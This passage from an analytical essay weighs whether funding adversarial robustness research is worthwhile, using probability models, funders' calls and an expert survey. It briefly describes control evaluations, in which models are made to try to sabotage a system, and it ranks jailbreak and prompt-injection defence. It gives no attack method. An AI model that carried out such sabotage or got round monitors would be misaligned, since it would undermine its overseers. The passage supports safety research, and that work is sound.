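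| Explanation | Chance of a stall | Probability after the stall | Chance of a stall, if researchers searched thoroughly | Probability after the stall, if researchers searched thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intractable | 95% | 40% | 95% | 49% |
| Ill-posed | 80% | 34% | 80% | 41% |
| Solvable by untried methods | 60% | 26% | 20% | 10% |

With the first set of chances, ten years of failure raise the probability of intractability only from 33% to 40%, because a stall was likely whichever explanation is true. The last two columns change one assumption. They suppose that researchers tried enough different ideas that they would probably have found a working method if one existed. The probability that an untried method would work then falls to 10%.

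The funder's starting view matters more than the stall. A funder who was already 70% sure that the problem is intractable, and split the other 30% equally, would move only to 76% using the first set of chances. An "ill-posed" problem isn't necessarily easy either, since the real problem may be harder than the benchmark.

It would therefore help a funder most to know how thoroughly researchers have searched. Economist Nicholas Wu models this uncertainty in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). In the model, someone spends resources to think up each new approach, which may be valid or flawed, and divides effort among the approaches. Even a valid approach takes longer to succeed if the problem is hard, so a failure could mean a flawed approach or a hard problem. Work on a flawed approach provides no information about how hard the problem is.

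A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being impossible. If it is possible, each approach has a 20% chance of being valid, and enough work on a valid approach always succeeds. When one approach fails, the probability that the problem is impossible rises only to 56%, however many years people spent on it. When ten separate approaches fail, it rises to 90%.

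In Wu's model, if a hard problem is merely slow to solve, the best policy is to never stop looking for new approaches and sometimes to return to abandoned ones, but if the problem is impossible, it is best to stop looking eventually. When an investor in the model pays an entrepreneur to solve a problem, the entrepreneur tends to spend too long on each approach and try too few new ones. If researchers who live on grants behave the same way, a funder who simply pays for more work on robustness will mostly get more variants of adversarial training.

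### The chance of success in the next ten years

A simple forecast comes from the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. After n years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Ten failed years therefore imply a chance of 10/21, or about 48%, that someone succeeds in the next ten. This estimate depends on strong assumptions. The rule treats the chance of success as unknown but the same every year, and it assumes that before the first year every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

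These assumptions fit adversarial robustness badly. They imply that in 2013 there was a 91% chance of a solution within ten years, which few researchers would have accepted. They also give almost no probability to the problem being impossible. If a funder had begun with a 10% chance that it was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace, ten failed years would raise that chance to 55%, and the forecast chance of a solution in the next ten years would be 21% instead of 48%.

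The result also depends on when the counting starts. Starting in 2013 gives 13 failed years and a result of 42%, while starting in 2004, with the first attacks on learned classifiers, gives 22 failed years and 30%. The years also differ, because researchers now have far more computing power, and both they and attackers can use AI agents. Robustness has improved gradually, so there may never be a single year in which someone solves it.

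Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests counting resources instead of years. The essay assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty and that people solve it once their total spending reaches that level. If nobody knows the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten, a reasonable approximation is that every doubling of the total is equally likely to bring success, up to some limit. After spending z without success, with an upper limit of y, the chance of success by the time the total reaches z′ is

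$$\frac{\ln(z'/z)}{\ln(y/z)}$$

Suppose the field has spent $1 billion so far and the problem could plausibly need up to $1 trillion (both figures are invented). Another ten years at the same rate would double the total spent and have a 10% chance of success. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible. If the funder thinks there is a 40% chance that this is one of them, the forecast falls to 6%. Laplace's rule gave 48% after the same ten years of failure, so these forecasts depend mostly on their assumptions.

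### Relying on robustness and paying for it

The decision to rely on robustness depends on the total chance of a solution in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one alignment strategy would work 90% of the time if its models were robust and never otherwise, while a fault-tolerant strategy would work 30% of the time. The first strategy is better only if the chance of a solution in time is above 33%. It would work about 5% of the time if that chance were 6%, and 18% of the time with FAR.AI's higher figure of 20%.

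The decision to fund robustness depends instead on how much the money changes the chance of a solution. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt recommends comparing what would happen with and without the extra investment. In the spending example, another $10 million raises that chance by about 0.14 percentage points, or 0.09 after allowing for a 40% chance that the problem is impossible to solve. If a solution would be worth $100 billion, the expected gain is about $87 million. The grant would break even if it raised the chance of a solution by 0.01 percentage points.

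A funder could therefore refuse to support any alignment plan that needs robust models and still pay for research on robustness, without contradiction. The expected gain is $87 million only if the solution arrives in time to be useful. If only half of the possible solutions would arrive in time, the expected gain is about $43 million.

Partial progress can justify the funding even if nobody ever solves the problem. If misuse of AI caused expected losses of $500 million a year, and a $10 million project improved safeguards enough to cut those losses by a tenth, the project would pay for itself in about ten weeks.

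However, partial progress can do harm if people trust it too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how companies should use incomplete evidence of robustness when deciding which risks to accept as an unsolved problem. Suppose a better safeguard halves the chance of a catastrophe, and the company responds by releasing a model that could do three times as much damage. The expected harm then rises by 50%. The value of partial robustness therefore depends partly on whether companies use it to make existing models safer or to justify releasing more dangerous ones.

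### What researchers and funders support

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argued for more robustness research in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), naming robustness as one of four safety problems ready for research. They wanted less focus on norm-bounded perturbations and more on visible changes, attacks the defender has not seen before, and attackers who can only send queries. They also suggested little-explored defences, such as comparing images from a car's several cameras, since an attack on one camera may not match what the others show.

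Hendrycks and colleagues thought this work should start early. They cited an estimate that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They also argued that expert review is no substitute for time. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for years before someone found the flaw. Flaws in published defences can also go unnoticed for years. If a funder waits until robustness is urgent, there won't be time for the years of attacks that would show whether a defence works.

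Ziosi and colleagues also call for more work, five years later. They note that one public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. To make attacks succeed less often, they recommend better methods of finding failures, larger-scale adversarial training and new algorithms. They organise safety measures by the engineering principle that designing a hazard out of a product is more reliable than adding a guard, because guards can fail. That is a reason to improve the model itself even when a company has good filters around it.

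In FAR.AI's 2023 post, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues put fault-tolerant alignment first but hoped that work on robustness would continue. They also raised a concern that the other two works don't address. One of the easiest ways to make a model more robust may be to make it more capable, so money meant for safety could speed up the development of dangerous systems. They advised safety researchers to try to close the gap between average and worst-case performance, not just improve worst-case performance.

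Recent funders have mostly chosen to support both robustness and methods that don't depend on it. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million over five months in *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Its guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), marks "alternatives to adversarial training" as a favourite. The foundation explains that adversarial training generalises poorly in language models and makes them less capable. It wants methods that improve a single model's worst behaviour without relying on monitors, which have weaknesses too, and preferably without having to find the prompts that cause failures.

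The guide also marks "control evaluations" as a favourite. In these tests, one team builds a system out of AI models and another makes some of those models try to sabotage it. So Open Philanthropy is paying people both to make models more robust and to build systems that stay safe when models misbehave.

The US government has made a similar choice. In June 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *AI Forge*, a guide to a programme it runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme's three research areas are interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs), AI control and adversarial robustness. The robustness projects cover poisoned training data, attackers who adapt, groups of AI agents, systems that keep learning after release, and better benchmarks.

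DARPA asks for less than perfect robustness. One of its goals is to make an AI attacker's work harder while keeping the defended system useful. Another project assumes that nobody can guarantee clean data for models trained on the internet, and aims to find ways to limit the damage from data that an attacker has altered. This is close to fault tolerance, although the programme classes it as robustness.

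Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is broader. It funds research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI, offering up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. Funders' priorities are only weak evidence about tractability, since funders may follow each other or respond to political pressure. But these choices show that funders can respond to the failures of adversarial training by paying for different methods.

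### Better uses for the money

A grant that returns more than it costs can still be a mistake if another grant would return more. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant how far solving the area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability meant how far an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. The survey ranked the 76 areas with enough responses by the product of their two average ratings.

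| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Adversarial training based on a model's outputs | 42 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 5 |
| Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

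This is the most direct evidence that the money has better uses, and it favours methods that work around untrustworthy models. But so few people rated each area that the exact ranks mean little. If one importance rating and one tractability rating for robustness to perturbations had each been two points higher, it would have ranked 44th instead of 65th. Its tractability rating of 3 means that, on average, the experts neither agreed nor disagreed that $10 million would bring significant progress. They gave their ratings between December 2024 and March 2025, before most of the recent gains in language-model safeguards.

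*Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises an agenda that the security company Irregular wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, informed by more than 20 experts. The agenda describes shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response as the most cost-effective priorities, because the field lacks such common tools. These would also help robustness research, where people have wasted years on defences that nobody tested properly. A funder could reasonably pay for better testing before more defences.

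The argument from neglectedness is stronger than the argument from either survey. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra dollar achieves less the more has already been spent, so $10 million achieves much more in a new field than in one that has already received $1 billion. FAR.AI's preference for fault-tolerant alignment follows naturally from this.

But the same reasoning can favour an untried robustness method, if earlier spending on adversarial training did little to test it. Suppose a new method has received only $20 million, has the same upper limit of $1 trillion, and has a one in 20 chance of being able to work at all. Another $10 million would give it about a 0.19% chance of success, roughly twice the 0.09% from adding the money to the field as a whole. Neglectedness is therefore a good reason not to fund another variant of adversarial training, but it doesn't justify rejecting every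 robustness project.

To apply this reasoning, funders need to know what others already fund, but often they don't. In a July white paper, the Paris Peace Forum (2026), which consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, describes AI safety investments as taking place in a "fog".

### Whether companies will pay anyway

Another objection is that companies will pay for robustness themselves, because customers won't trust products that attackers can easily control. Their incentive is growing, as Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that revenues from frontier models, the most capable ones, rose by over 400% in a year. Gleave and colleagues thought that after transformative AI, spending on robustness could match today's spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget. Anthropic already pays for better safeguards,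 such as its classifiers.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that such incentives are enough, because competition also pushes companies to take shortcuts. Their example is the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in a hurry to keep up with a competitor. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, even though aircraft makers have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes and a mature regulator oversees them. Hendrycks and colleagues added that strong safety rules usually arrive only after a disaster.

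A company also has little financial reason to prevent losses that it won't have to pay for. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, but the company would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion. Preventing the attack would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $10 million to the company. This gap is largest for catastrophes, the harms that most concern alignment researchers.

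DARPA makes a related case for public funding, arguing that industry neglects many national security problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". DARPA has an interest in saying this because it justifies its own programme, but the incentives do differ. A chatbot company has little reason to pay for a system that must keep working while an enemy state feeds it false data. Joe O'Brien, who led the expert survey, welcomed the plan for the programme in a response published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and asked the government to add other important topics, especially ones that industry neglects.

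The objection is strongest for work that directly protects a company's product, such as the improvements to reward models that Ryan Greenblatt expected companies to make. If there is an 80% chance that a company would have funded the same $10 million project at the same time, the grant's expected gain falls from $87 million to about $17 million. That is still more than the project's cost, but other projects could easily offer a larger gain. The grant keeps more of its value if it pays for work that companies would not do or would keep secret, such as independent attacks on published defences, or safeguards that competitors can copy.
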